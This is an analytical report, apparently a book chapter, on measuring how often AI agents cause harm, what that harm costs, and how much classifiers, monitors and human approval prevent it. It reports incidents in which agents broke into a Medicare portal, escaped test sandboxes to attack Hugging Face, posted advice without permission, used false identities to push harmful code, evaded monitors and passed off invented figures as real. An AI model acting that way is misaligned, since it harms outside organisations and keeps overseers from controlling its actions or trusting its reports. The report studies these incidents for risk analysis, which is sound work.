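The Australian case took even longer to surface. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later,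 12 weeks after the breach, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The response included overnight work by security analysts, a forensic investigation, a government taskforce and a request to move the data off the old system. The government has given no dollar figure, but the response very likely cost more than the direct damage from the lost statistics.

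According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed its advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and carried out a security review. The cost of this incident isn't public either. An analyst also has to decide whether to count it as harm by an agent, since a more careful employee could have prevented it.

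### Why the count keeps growing

People found most of these cases by searching for them. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare breach nearly two months after it happened, in a review of its models' past activity.

OpenAI's count kept rising as its review went on. In mid-September it disclosed six further incidents, and by late September it had notified dozens of outside organisations. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* then put the number of organisations at more than a hundred and reported that about 50 petabytes of data remained to be reviewed over several months. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four more incidents, including two that OpenAI rated critical and had taken months to discover or disclose.

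Some of the rise in this series reflects searching for incidents, because events from June entered the public record in September. Agents may also have become more dangerous over the same period, but a count of disclosures can't separate the two effects. Faster detection will change the count again. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to report another improper access to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

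OpenAI's search covered "billions" of test and training runs, which allows only a rough estimate of how often agents cause harm. If there were 2 billion runs and 100 affected organisations, one organisation was affected for every 20 million runs. That rate may understate the risk, because the review is unfinished and runs with no route to the internet had little chance of harming an outsider. It also counts affected organisations rather than the runs that contributed to harm, and hundreds of runs contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

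### The rates that exist

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. In August 2026, its *Incident Report* described a cybersecurity challenge that the institute had run 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

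| Tests | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action or access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| Anthropic, all models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

The 8% applies to AISI's test conditions, not to ordinary use. AISI asked the agents to solve a hacking problem, gave them open internet access, and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the problem appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

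The figure is uncertain even for this one test. The runs weren't independent, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Even if the runs had been independent, ten in 122 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

The count also measures behaviour rather than loss. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so an analyst who counts only harm would record zero cases in 122 runs. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it were 2.4%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in that many runs.

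Anthropic's rate is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's, although both come from cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards. Much of the gap probably arises because Anthropic divided by every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even though most of its tests are meant to have no connection. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be 0.6%. Anthropic also counted only successful access to an organisation's systems, whereas AISI included failed attempts.

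AISI's 8% may be a ceiling on how often agents attack strangers in ordinary use, but it does not cover accidental harm, which AISI's test did not measure. A coding agent at work, for example, often has access to a live database and can delete the wrong table without intending to break a rule.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same Australian committee that the company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is the closest thing to a rate for a broader range of use. If Anthropic checked 300 million records, and the search would have caught every case, the true rate is probably below 1 in 100 million. This covers one kind of harm in one country. Anthropic's figures on serious harm in Claude Code are closer to everyday work, but they are shares of flagged sessions, reported without the total number of sessions.

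A company's own logs are a better guide to common harms. If the software company kept careful records for four weeks and found 40 harmful commands among 4,000, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 0.7% and 1.4%. That is accurate enough for most decisions about a safeguard. Logs are less useful for rare harms. If one command in 100,000 deleted a database, the company would wait almost two years, on average, to see the first case.

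### What a harm costs

None of the four cases has a published dollar figure for the damage. The only figure available is for OpenAI's review, which *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) put at $500,000 a day. This figure is secondhand and comes from a news site, so it deserves little weight. If it were right and the review lasted 90 days, the investigation would have cost $45 million, or $450,000 for each of 100 notified organisations, excluding the organisations' own losses.

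An analyst can instead estimate the loss by adding up its parts. Suppose an agent leaks the records of 10,000 of the software company's customers. Three programmers spend a week on repairs at $60 an hour, which costs $7,200. An outside investigator charges $30,000, and notifying the customers costs $1 each, bringing the bill to $47,200. If 2% of the customers then leave, and each would have brought in $500 of profit, the company loses another $100,000, for a total of $147,200. The lost customers account for about two thirds of that total, and their number is the hardest part to predict. If 10% left, the total would be about $547,000.

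Breaches by human hackers suggest how large such losses can get. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several from Australia. A 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank exposed the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. Another at MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, exposed information about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, a form of insolvency. Anthropic's worst case was far smaller, at several hundred rows. But the size of a leak depends partly on what the agent can reach, so a company whose agents can read millions of records should allow for a loss of that size.

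An average taken from a small sample can miss rare, large losses. If 99 leaks cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $110,000, but someone who has seen only the first 50 leaks will most likely estimate $10,000.

### What insurers know

A single company sees too few large losses to measure them, but an insurer can pool the records of many customers. It sets premiums by multiplying the frequency of losses by their severity, then adding its expenses and a margin. If insurers had good data on agents, their premiums would help check other estimates.

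In 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents. According to its summary, insurers already carry a good deal of agent risk, but most of it is unpriced and falls under policies they wrote for other purposes. This is known as silent coverage. Because the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistake that it never considered when it set the premium. Meanwhile, more and more policies exclude AI.

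A company therefore has to check how its policy defines a covered event. A policy against hacking might cover losses if an outsider hijacks the software company's agent, but not if the agent deletes the database by mistake, because nobody attacked. A liability policy might cover claims from customers who lost access, but not the company's own repair work. If either policy excludes losses that involve AI, the company could be uninsured in both cases.

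The payout also depends on the deductible, which the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose the software company buys cover with a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. The insurer would pay nothing towards the ten $200 harms each week or a $5,000 deletion, but it would pay $137,200 of the $147,200 leak. If a lawsuit raised the loss to $3 million, the company would still have to pay $2 million itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

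Insurers have too few claims to set an accurate price. Suppose an insurer covers 500 similar companies for a year and receives five claims, averaging $200,000. That suggests a claim rate of 1% a year and an expected loss of $2,000 per company. But five claims could also arise if the true rate were as low as 0.3% or as high as 2.3%, so the expected loss could be anywhere between about $650 and $4,700. With 500 claims from 50,000 companies, the range would narrow to between about $1,800 and $2,200. These ranges also assume that the average claim size is known, but five claims are too few to establish it.

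More claims data would only partly help insurers price this risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the technology changes too quickly for traditional pricing methods, which rely on past losses. Five years of claims would mostly involve agents that customers no longer used. The paper also argues that agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability, which makes incidents more severe. Insurers also rely on customers not all claiming at once, but many customers use models from the same few developers, so one fault could affect them all.

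The plan has eight parts: collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes, setting standards, designing contracts, selecting risks, pricing them, monitoring customers and managing claims. One of its precedents is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists study settled malpractice claims. The project is useful for learning what goes wrong, but it doesn't record how many operations went well, so its claims alone can't give a rate of harm.

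Insurers of AI agents could avoid this weakness if they also recorded how many actions each customer's agents take, what the agents can access, which model they use and which safeguards are in place. Claims alone would only add anecdotes, but with this information an insurer could compare losses per million actions with and without a particular safeguard.

Loss estimates from companies that sell AI insurance need particular care. A seller gains if customers believe losses are common and large, so it may advertise the worst cases. The premium it charges is better evidence than its marketing, because an insurer that sets premiums too low loses money. But a premium includes the insurer's costs, its profit and an allowance for uncertainty, as well as expected losses. If the software company received a quote of $5,000 a year, it should not assume it can expect to lose that much.

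Forecasts of market size don't help much either without a loss rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a projection that agents will handle trillions of dollars in transactions by 2030. On $1 trillion in transactions, a loss rate of 0.01% would mean $100 million in losses, and a rate of 1% would mean $10 billion.

### The harms that people count least

Records of losses rarely include near misses, though these can be the best warning of a larger harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the internet when it wasn't allowed to. Staff who handled a software outage in July repaired the service without knowing how significant such behaviour was, and the tests resumed.

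In September, an agent in training similarly reached a public chatbot from an isolated environment. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found earlier cases like this that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. When an agent failed to get the information it was seeking, the company's process sometimes counted that failure as a sign that the agent hadn't left its environment. A person began reviewing the September case within minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

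Near misses can also improve an estimate of frequency. Suppose the software company's agents try to delete a live table 40 times a year and fail because they lack the password. If the company thinks one attempt in 20 would succeed without that limit, it can expect two deletions a year after removing it. A count of 40 attempts is proportionally much steadier than a count of two deletions. The ratio is the weak point, because at one in 100 the company should expect a deletion only about every two and a half years.

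Small errors go uncounted for a different reason, which is that nobody reports five wasted minutes. If 50 programmers each lose five minutes a day to an agent's mistakes, at $60 an hour, their company loses $62,500 over 250 working days. That is slightly more than it would lose from a dozen $5,000 database deletions, but each loss is too small to exceed any insurance deductible or make the news.

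Some small errors also go unnoticed by the person they affect. In one case from IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), a model handling a routine question about earnings in a Californian county used an exposed access key without authorisation, still failed to find the figures, and presented invented ones as real. A user who trusted those figures would have no reason to report a loss, even if a bad decision followed.

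Losses to outsiders are the hardest to count from the accounts of the company that runs the agent. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords, collected information meant for internal use and got around paywalls. Each of these acts may cost the other party little. But Hugging Face passed some of the work on to its users when it advised them to replace their access tokens. If 100,000 users had each spent five minutes on this, at $60 an hour, the cost would have been $500,000, and neither company's accounts would have included it.

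Outsiders often can't report a loss because they don't know about it unless the developer tells them, as with Services Australia and the organisations that Anthropic contacted. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it. The government announced in November that it would introduce one. Infobae notes that the announcement did not define when a model counts as out of control. The law will produce a fuller list of incidents, but regulators will be able to calculate how often incidents occur only if they also require companies to report how many runs their agents made.

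## How much harm does a safeguard really prevent?

The software company's calculation assumes that its safeguard prevents 80% of a $2,000 weekly loss. The safeguard costs $700 a week, so it breaks even if it prevents 35%. A figure like 80% usually comes from a test, and a safeguard can prevent far less in use. The test may have had too few cases, or the wrong kind. In use, the response may come too late, another safeguard may already stop the same harms, or people and agents may change their behaviour.

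### Small samples

In March, Anthropic's classifier missed nine of 52 real overreaching actions, or 17%. Another 52 actions would probably have given a different figure by chance alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Over many repeated samples, 95% of ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

If the software company's harms resembled those 52, the classifier would fail to prevent between $180 and $600 of its weekly loss. It would be worth paying $700 a week for the classifier at either end of that range. But the range is too wide to show whether a rival product that misses 12% is any better. Halving the range would take about four times as many cases. These are hard to collect because, as Anthropic explains, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it.

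A small sample gives even less information about dollar losses. Suppose that 51 of the 52 actions would have cost $200 each and the other $50,000. The classifier missed nine actions, or 17%. Those misses let through 3% of the total loss if they were all $200 actions, but 86% if they included the $50,000 one.

Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

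Trajectory Labs tried to hijack each Claude model in auto mode 720 times and never succeeded, so by this rule the success rate is below about 0.4%. However, according to Anthropic, those attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeating a scenario almost always gives the same result, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. If a company's agents face 1,000 such attacks a year and each success costs $10,000, the upper limit on its expected annual loss rises from about $42,000 to $420,000. In either case, the true loss could be close to zero.

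### Unrepresentative tests

A larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong cases. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. This interval is narrow, but it doesn't overlap with the one for real overreaching actions. A company worried about overreach would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the larger test.

Tests often overstate how well a classifier works because their cases come from the same sources as its training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on the usual test, but 0.912 when tested on whole datasets excluded from its training. It ranked about 9% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.3% because it had partly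 learned the quirks of particular datasets.

A change of model can also invalidate a test. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) studied a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with a record of its healthy runs. The monitor had an AUC of 0.527 when it was calibrated on one company's model and used on another's, and 0.885 after it was recalibrated on the second model. A monitor that reads commands for their meaning may transfer better, but a company that switches models shouldn't assume the old catch rate still holds.

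Improving a safeguard can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against Apollo Research's attacks, the classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had originally missed 12 of every 100 attacks, it would now catch about six of those 12 but miss about two of the other 88. After every update, a company should therefore rerun old test cases as well as the ones the update was meant to fix.

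An unrepresentative test can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warns that the resulting 7% miss rate isn't the rate on real traffic.

Replaying a past incident has the opposite bias. While investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's detection of the types of behaviour involved. If the system tested in the replay included those improvements, its early alert is a poor guide to how it would handle a different kind of incident.

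### Slow response

An alert can prevent only the loss that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the software company buys a monitor that detects 90% of harms and stops the agent an hour after each detected harm begins. OpenAI's targets allow roughly that delay for its most serious alerts. The table splits the company's weekly loss by how quickly it builds up.

| Kind of harm | Weekly loss without the monitor | Share still to come after an hour | Loss prevented |
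|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, such as a deletion | $1,000 | 0% | $0 |
| A leak that grows steadily for two hours | $600 | 50% | $270 |
| A fault that builds up over days | $400 | Nearly 100% | $360 |
| Total | $2,000 | | $630 |

The monitor detects 90% of the harms but prevents only 32% of the loss, which is below the 35% needed to justify spending $700 a week. Responding within five minutes would prevent about $250 more, enough for the monitor to pay for itself. No realistic response time would reduce the $1,000 of instant harm.

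Stopping the loss also requires the right response. After its agents caused a software outage in early July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. But agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was finished, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests in response to a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

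### Overlapping misses

Anthropic's study of planted commands had the testers and the classifier judge the same 1,053 commands, so it shows how often two safeguards can miss the same ones.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14% of all the commands but only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The 95% interval for six in 116 is about 2% to 11%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and classifiers.

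At these rates, the classifier would leave the software company with $220 of weekly loss. Adding human approvals would save $11 of that, compared with $30 if the two checks' misses were independent. Neither saving would justify the $167 a week that ten-second approvals cost. Overlap between the misses matters more when both checks are good, because multiplying two low miss rates gives a very low combined rate, which is correct only if the misses are independent.

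*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. Automated checks are cheap, so a company can check more of its work. But if "checker and doer share failure modes", the checker accepts the mistakes that the agent is most likely to make. The share of work that passes a check can then hold steady while quality falls. Catalini and colleagues assume this effect in their economic model and don't measure it.

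*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on different tasks, comparing the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models that graded less accurate models scored them too highly, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

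Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Ten small judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. The effective number of independent judges is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 therefore provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The researchers add that this doesn't mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

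GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Buying a second checker from another company may not help much, because the correlation was about the same for advanced models from different providers (0.42) as for models from a single provider (0.40).

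The correlation also gives the share of harmful actions that two checkers both miss. If each has a miss rate of *m*, the joint miss rate is:

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Suppose the software company uses two AI checkers that each miss 8% of its loss. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.64%, and the second checker would save the company $147 a week. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 4.8%, and the second would save only $65. The 0.56 comes from picking the better answer and may not apply to spotting a dangerous command, but a company without its own measurement shouldn't assume that the correlation is zero.

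Mixing different kinds of AI judges is only a partial remedy for the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between advanced judges and small ones, but on their main test, a vote among 11 judges of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three advanced judges from different companies. On a second test, of answer safety, the mixed group did better (71% compared with 68%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model, and that combining two kinds of judge in a cascade gained little. Backups and spending limits aren't subject to these shared errors.

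Shared blind spots also affect how a company should test. A language model that reviews an agent's actions may be more likely to approve the agent's own mistakes than commands planted by researchers, because another model has already failed to rule those mistakes out.

### Changed behaviour

People may pay less attention once they know a monitor is there. Suppose the software company's programmers already watch their agents and stop five harmful commands a week, while another ten get through. The company installs a monitor and the programmers stop watching, so all 15 now reach the monitor. If it stops 80% of them, three get through instead of two, and the monitor saves $1,400 a week instead of $1,600.

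A weak monitor could increase harm. If it stopped only 19% of harmful commands, as auto mode did in Ji and colleagues' stress test, about 12 would get through each week instead of ten. A monitor that completely replaces people's attention reduces harm only if it stops a larger share than they did, which here is a third. The company should count its programmers' saved attention as a benefit, but that benefit may not be worth the extra harm.

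There is little direct evidence on how much attention people withdraw. He et al. found that human review fell as AI review spread, but the number of changes per reviewer also doubled, which alone could explain the fall. Attention also changes over time, with or without a monitor. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, so a short trial of human review would overstate how well it works over a full day.

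A safeguard can also lead a company to use its agents more. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave agents running for hours. If the software company doubled its commands to 2,000 a week, the loss that the safeguard fails to prevent would double from $400 to $800, even though the catch rate stayed at 80%. An analyst should weigh that extra loss against the value of the extra work.

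Agents' behaviour can change too. Developers report that some models can evade monitoring in adversarial tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. That rate doesn't measure the share of harm that escaped a monitor, but it is another reason to repeat tests when the model changes.

### Measuring prevention directly

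A company can avoid some of these problems with a randomised rollout, in which it gives the safeguard to a random half of its programmers and compares their losses in real use with those of the other half. The difference includes the effects of slow responses, overlap with other safeguards and any loss of attention. Random assignment also avoids the problem in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where users chose their own mode.

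Suppose the software company runs such a trial for four weeks, with 500 commands a week in each half. It would expect about 20 harmful commands to get through without the safeguard and four with it. Those counts would put the reduction in harm between about 40% and 95%. Even the low end would justify the purchase if each harmful command cost about the same, because the safeguard only has to prevent 35% of the harm. The range would be wider if a few careless programmers caused most of the harm. Leaving half the work unprotected would cost the company about $1,800 in lost net benefit over the four weeks.

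The same design can't measure rare harms. If one command in 100,000 deletes a database, the company would need two million commands, half of them with the safeguard, to expect ten deletions without it and two with it. At 1,000 commands a week, that would take more than 38 years. Withholding protection from half the company for that long would also be hard to justify.

Planted test cases are more practical for rare harms. The company inserts a dangerous-looking command into ordinary work, without letting it run, and records whether the safeguard stops it and how quickly people respond. It can plant 300 deletions in a month instead of waiting centuries for 300 real ones. Repeating the test can show whether people have become less attentive. But planted cases can't show how often real harms occur or how much damage they do, and the measured catch rate will be too high if the cases are easier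 to catch than real mistakes. Reusing the agent's own past mistakes as test cases would reduce that overestimate.

In an audit, people look for real misses by inspecting actions that the safeguard allowed. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate but a very noisy one when failures are rare. If a safeguard has allowed a million commands, 100 of them harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would most likely contain none of the harmful ones.

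The company could instead sample more heavily where it expects trouble. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful commands are among the 20,000 that change live data. If the company inspects 1,500 of those, it should find about six, which scales up to an estimate of 80. But this measures misses well only where the company already suspected them. If it uses its other 1,500 inspections on the remaining 980,000 commands, it will probably find no harmful ones, and by the rule of three, there could still be almost 2,000 among them.

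Counting incidents before and after the company installs a safeguard is the cheapest method and uses real losses, but it is also the easiest to misread. If incidents fall from 12 in one quarter to six in the next, a difference that large would occur about one time in four even if nothing had changed. The company may also have switched models or given its agents different work. If its agents ran twice as many commands in the second quarter, incidents per command fell by 75%, not 50%.

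Better detection can hide a real drop in harm. Suppose 12 harms happened in the first quarter, but people noticed only six. In the second quarter, six harms happened and a new monitor detected them all. The recorded count would stay at six even though the number of harms had halved. To correct for this, the company could run the new monitor on the first quarter's logs before comparing the two quarters.

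## What does the calculation say for a company that runs coding agents?

Suppose a company's coding agents make a million tool calls a month. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of 6,000 coding sessions that averaged about 59 tool calls each. At that rate, 200 programmers each running four sessions per working day would generate about a million calls a month.

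To approve calls before they run, the company can have a programmer glance at each one or have a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode judge them.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 million a month | Assumed |
| Probability that a call does harm | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed |
| Average loss from a harmful call | $20,000 | Assumed |
| Quick approval: cost | 5 seconds at $100 an hour | Assumed |
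| Quick approval: share of loss prevented | 13.6% | Measured on planted commands |
| Classifier: cost of checking a call | $0.002 | Assumed |
| Classifier: false alarm rate | 0.4% | Measured on real calls |
| Classifier: cost of a false alarm | $0.05 | Assumed |
| Classifier: share of loss prevented | 89% | Measured on planted commands |

All three measured values come from Anthropic. Using the two catch rates here assumes that each safeguard catches expensive harms as often as cheap ones. The 5-cent cost of a false alarm is based on Anthropic's statement that a wrongly blocked agent usually just has to try again.

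With these inputs, the company can expect ten harmful calls a month and a loss of $200,000, or 20 cents per call.

Quick approval would take 1,389 hours a month, which is more than eight full-time jobs. It would cost about $139,000 and prevent $27,200 of loss. The classifier would cost $2,200, including $200 for false alarms, and prevent $178,000 of loss.

Quick approval breaks even when the harm is about $1.02 per call, and the classifier breaks even at $0.0025. The company's 20 cents is about a fifth of the first figure and 80 times the second. Programmers would have to decide in less than a second for quick approval to pay for itself at this level of risk.

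### Adding people to the classifier

The classifier still misses commands that cause $22,000 of losses a month. The company could ask programmers to approve everything the classifier passes, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed. At that rate, quick approval would prevent about $1,100 of that monthly loss and cost about $138,000.

Careful review of a few calls looks better. Suppose a programmer spends five minutes on each of the 1,000 riskiest calls that the classifier passes. If those calls account for 90% of the remaining loss, and the review prevents 60% of that share, the company avoids about $11,900 in losses.

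| Safeguard | Monthly cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval alone | $138,900 | $27,200 | −$111,700 |
| Classifier alone | $2,200 | $178,000 | $175,800 |
| Quick approval added to the classifier | $138,300 | $1,100 | −$137,200 |
| Careful review added to the classifier | $8,300 | $11,900 | $3,500 |

The $3,500 is uncertain because it depends on the 90% and the 60%, and neither comes from data. Careful review costs more than it saves if it catches less than 42% of the loss in those 1,000 calls, or if those calls carry less than 63% of the remaining loss. The testers' 5% is some reason to doubt the 60%, although the testers were clicking through prompts, not spending five minutes on each.

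### Varying the inputs

The probability of harm and the average loss are the least certain inputs. If the probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and the average loss is between $1,000 and $1 million, the expected loss is between $1,000 and $100 million a month. The table shows the expected monthly loss in each case and the safeguards that would pay for themselves.

| Probability of harm | Average loss $1,000 | Average loss $20,000 | Average loss $1 million |
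|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $1,000: none | $20,000: classifier | $1 million: classifier, careful review |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000: classifier | $200,000: classifier, careful review | $10 million: classifier, careful review |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000: classifier | $2 million: classifier, careful review | $100 million: all three |

In the case with the lowest expected loss, the classifier prevents $890 of loss and costs $2,200, so it isn't worth buying. It is worth buying in the other eight cases. To decide to buy it, the company only needs to know that its expected loss is above about $2,500 a month.

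Careful review breaks even at an expected loss of about $140,000 a month. The starting estimate of $200,000 isn't far above that, so a modest error in either input could reverse the decision. Adding quick approval to the other two safeguards is worth the cost only in the most expensive case, where the company would suffer 100 losses of $1 million each month. A company facing losses that large should take away its agents' access rather than hire more people to approve their calls.

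The next table ranks the inputs by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their starting values. The share of loss prevented ranges across the test results for auto mode, from the 19% that Ji and colleagues found with ambiguous requests to the 94% that Anthropic found with synthetic data leaks. The highest false alarm rate also comes from Ji and colleagues.

| Input | Range | Classifier's monthly net benefit |
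|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $1,000 to $1 million | $6,700 to $8.9 million |
| Probability of harm | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | $15,600 to $1.8 million |
| Share of loss prevented | 19% to 94% | $35,800 to $185,800 |
| Cost of checking a call | $0 to $0.02 | $157,800 to $177,800 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.05 to $5 | $156,000 to $175,800 |
| False alarm rate | 0.4% to 20% | $166,000 to $175,800 |

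The average loss matters most, partly because it has the widest range (a factor of 1,000, compared with 100 for the probability). The catch rate matters much less than either, although developers focus mostly on it when they test safeguards. A company that wants a better estimate should therefore find out how much its harms cost before it pays for another test of the classifier.

Changing one input at a time can hide a bad combination. A 20% false alarm rate costs little if the agent recovers by itself, and false alarms at $5 each cost little if they are rare. But with a 20% rate and $5 per false alarm, the false alarms would cost $1 million a month, and the classifier would leave the company $824,000 worse off. No other pair in the table causes as large a loss. Before it switches on a classifier, the company should check that its agents recover from a block without help.

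The calculation also leaves out delay. Wu and colleagues tested a similar approver that took about 3.3 seconds per decision, or 917 hours over a million calls. This delay costs almost nothing if the agents work unattended. If a programmer on $100 an hour waited through all of it, the cost would be $91,700, about 40 times the classifier's other costs but still less than the loss the classifier prevents. The actual delay would be shorter, because many calls skip the classifier.

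### Replacing assumptions with evidence

The best available evidence on the probability of harm comes from Tang and colleagues. They collected 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 public code repositories and used a language model to find episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118, and in 11 of them the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. If the sessions averaged 59 tool calls, that is about one such harm per 110,000 calls, close to the assumed 1 in 100,000.

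That average comes from command-line sessions, but most of the 20,574 sessions were in a code editor, where agents may make fewer calls. The published percentages imply that about six of the 11 harms happened in the 8,343 command-line sessions. Counting only those sessions gives a rate of about 1 harm in 82,000 calls, so applying the command-line average to all sessions doesn't change the estimate much.

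The study has larger weaknesses. With only 11 cases, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 1 in 220,000 to 1 in 62,000. The language model's severity rating matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 sampled episodes. The model classified about 14,600 episodes as causing only wasted effort or lost trust. If the damage in one in 1,000 of those was actually hard to reverse, the count would rise from 11 to about 26. The study also misses harm that developers never mentioned in the chat, and developers who publish their sessions may not be typical.

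The baseline rate of 1 in 110,000 is also a problem because it was measured with some human oversight in place. Developers were present in these sessions and could interrupt the agent. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection is unlikely to last as agents do longer jobs in the background. A company that leaves its agents unattended should expect a higher rate.

There is no comparable source for the average loss. The hard-to-reverse episodes include an agent that finalised a software release without confirmation, one that rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work, and one that downgraded core software packages. Many harms like these might cost $2,000 to repair, so $20,000 looks high for a typical case, but it could still be right as an average. If ten of the 11 harms cost $2,000 each and the other cost $200,000, the average would be $20,000.

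*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.44 million in 2025, which can serve as an upper value for the loss from a mistake. Few of a coding agent's mistakes become breaches of that size, but if one in 222 did, those breaches alone would bring the average loss to $20,000 per mistake.

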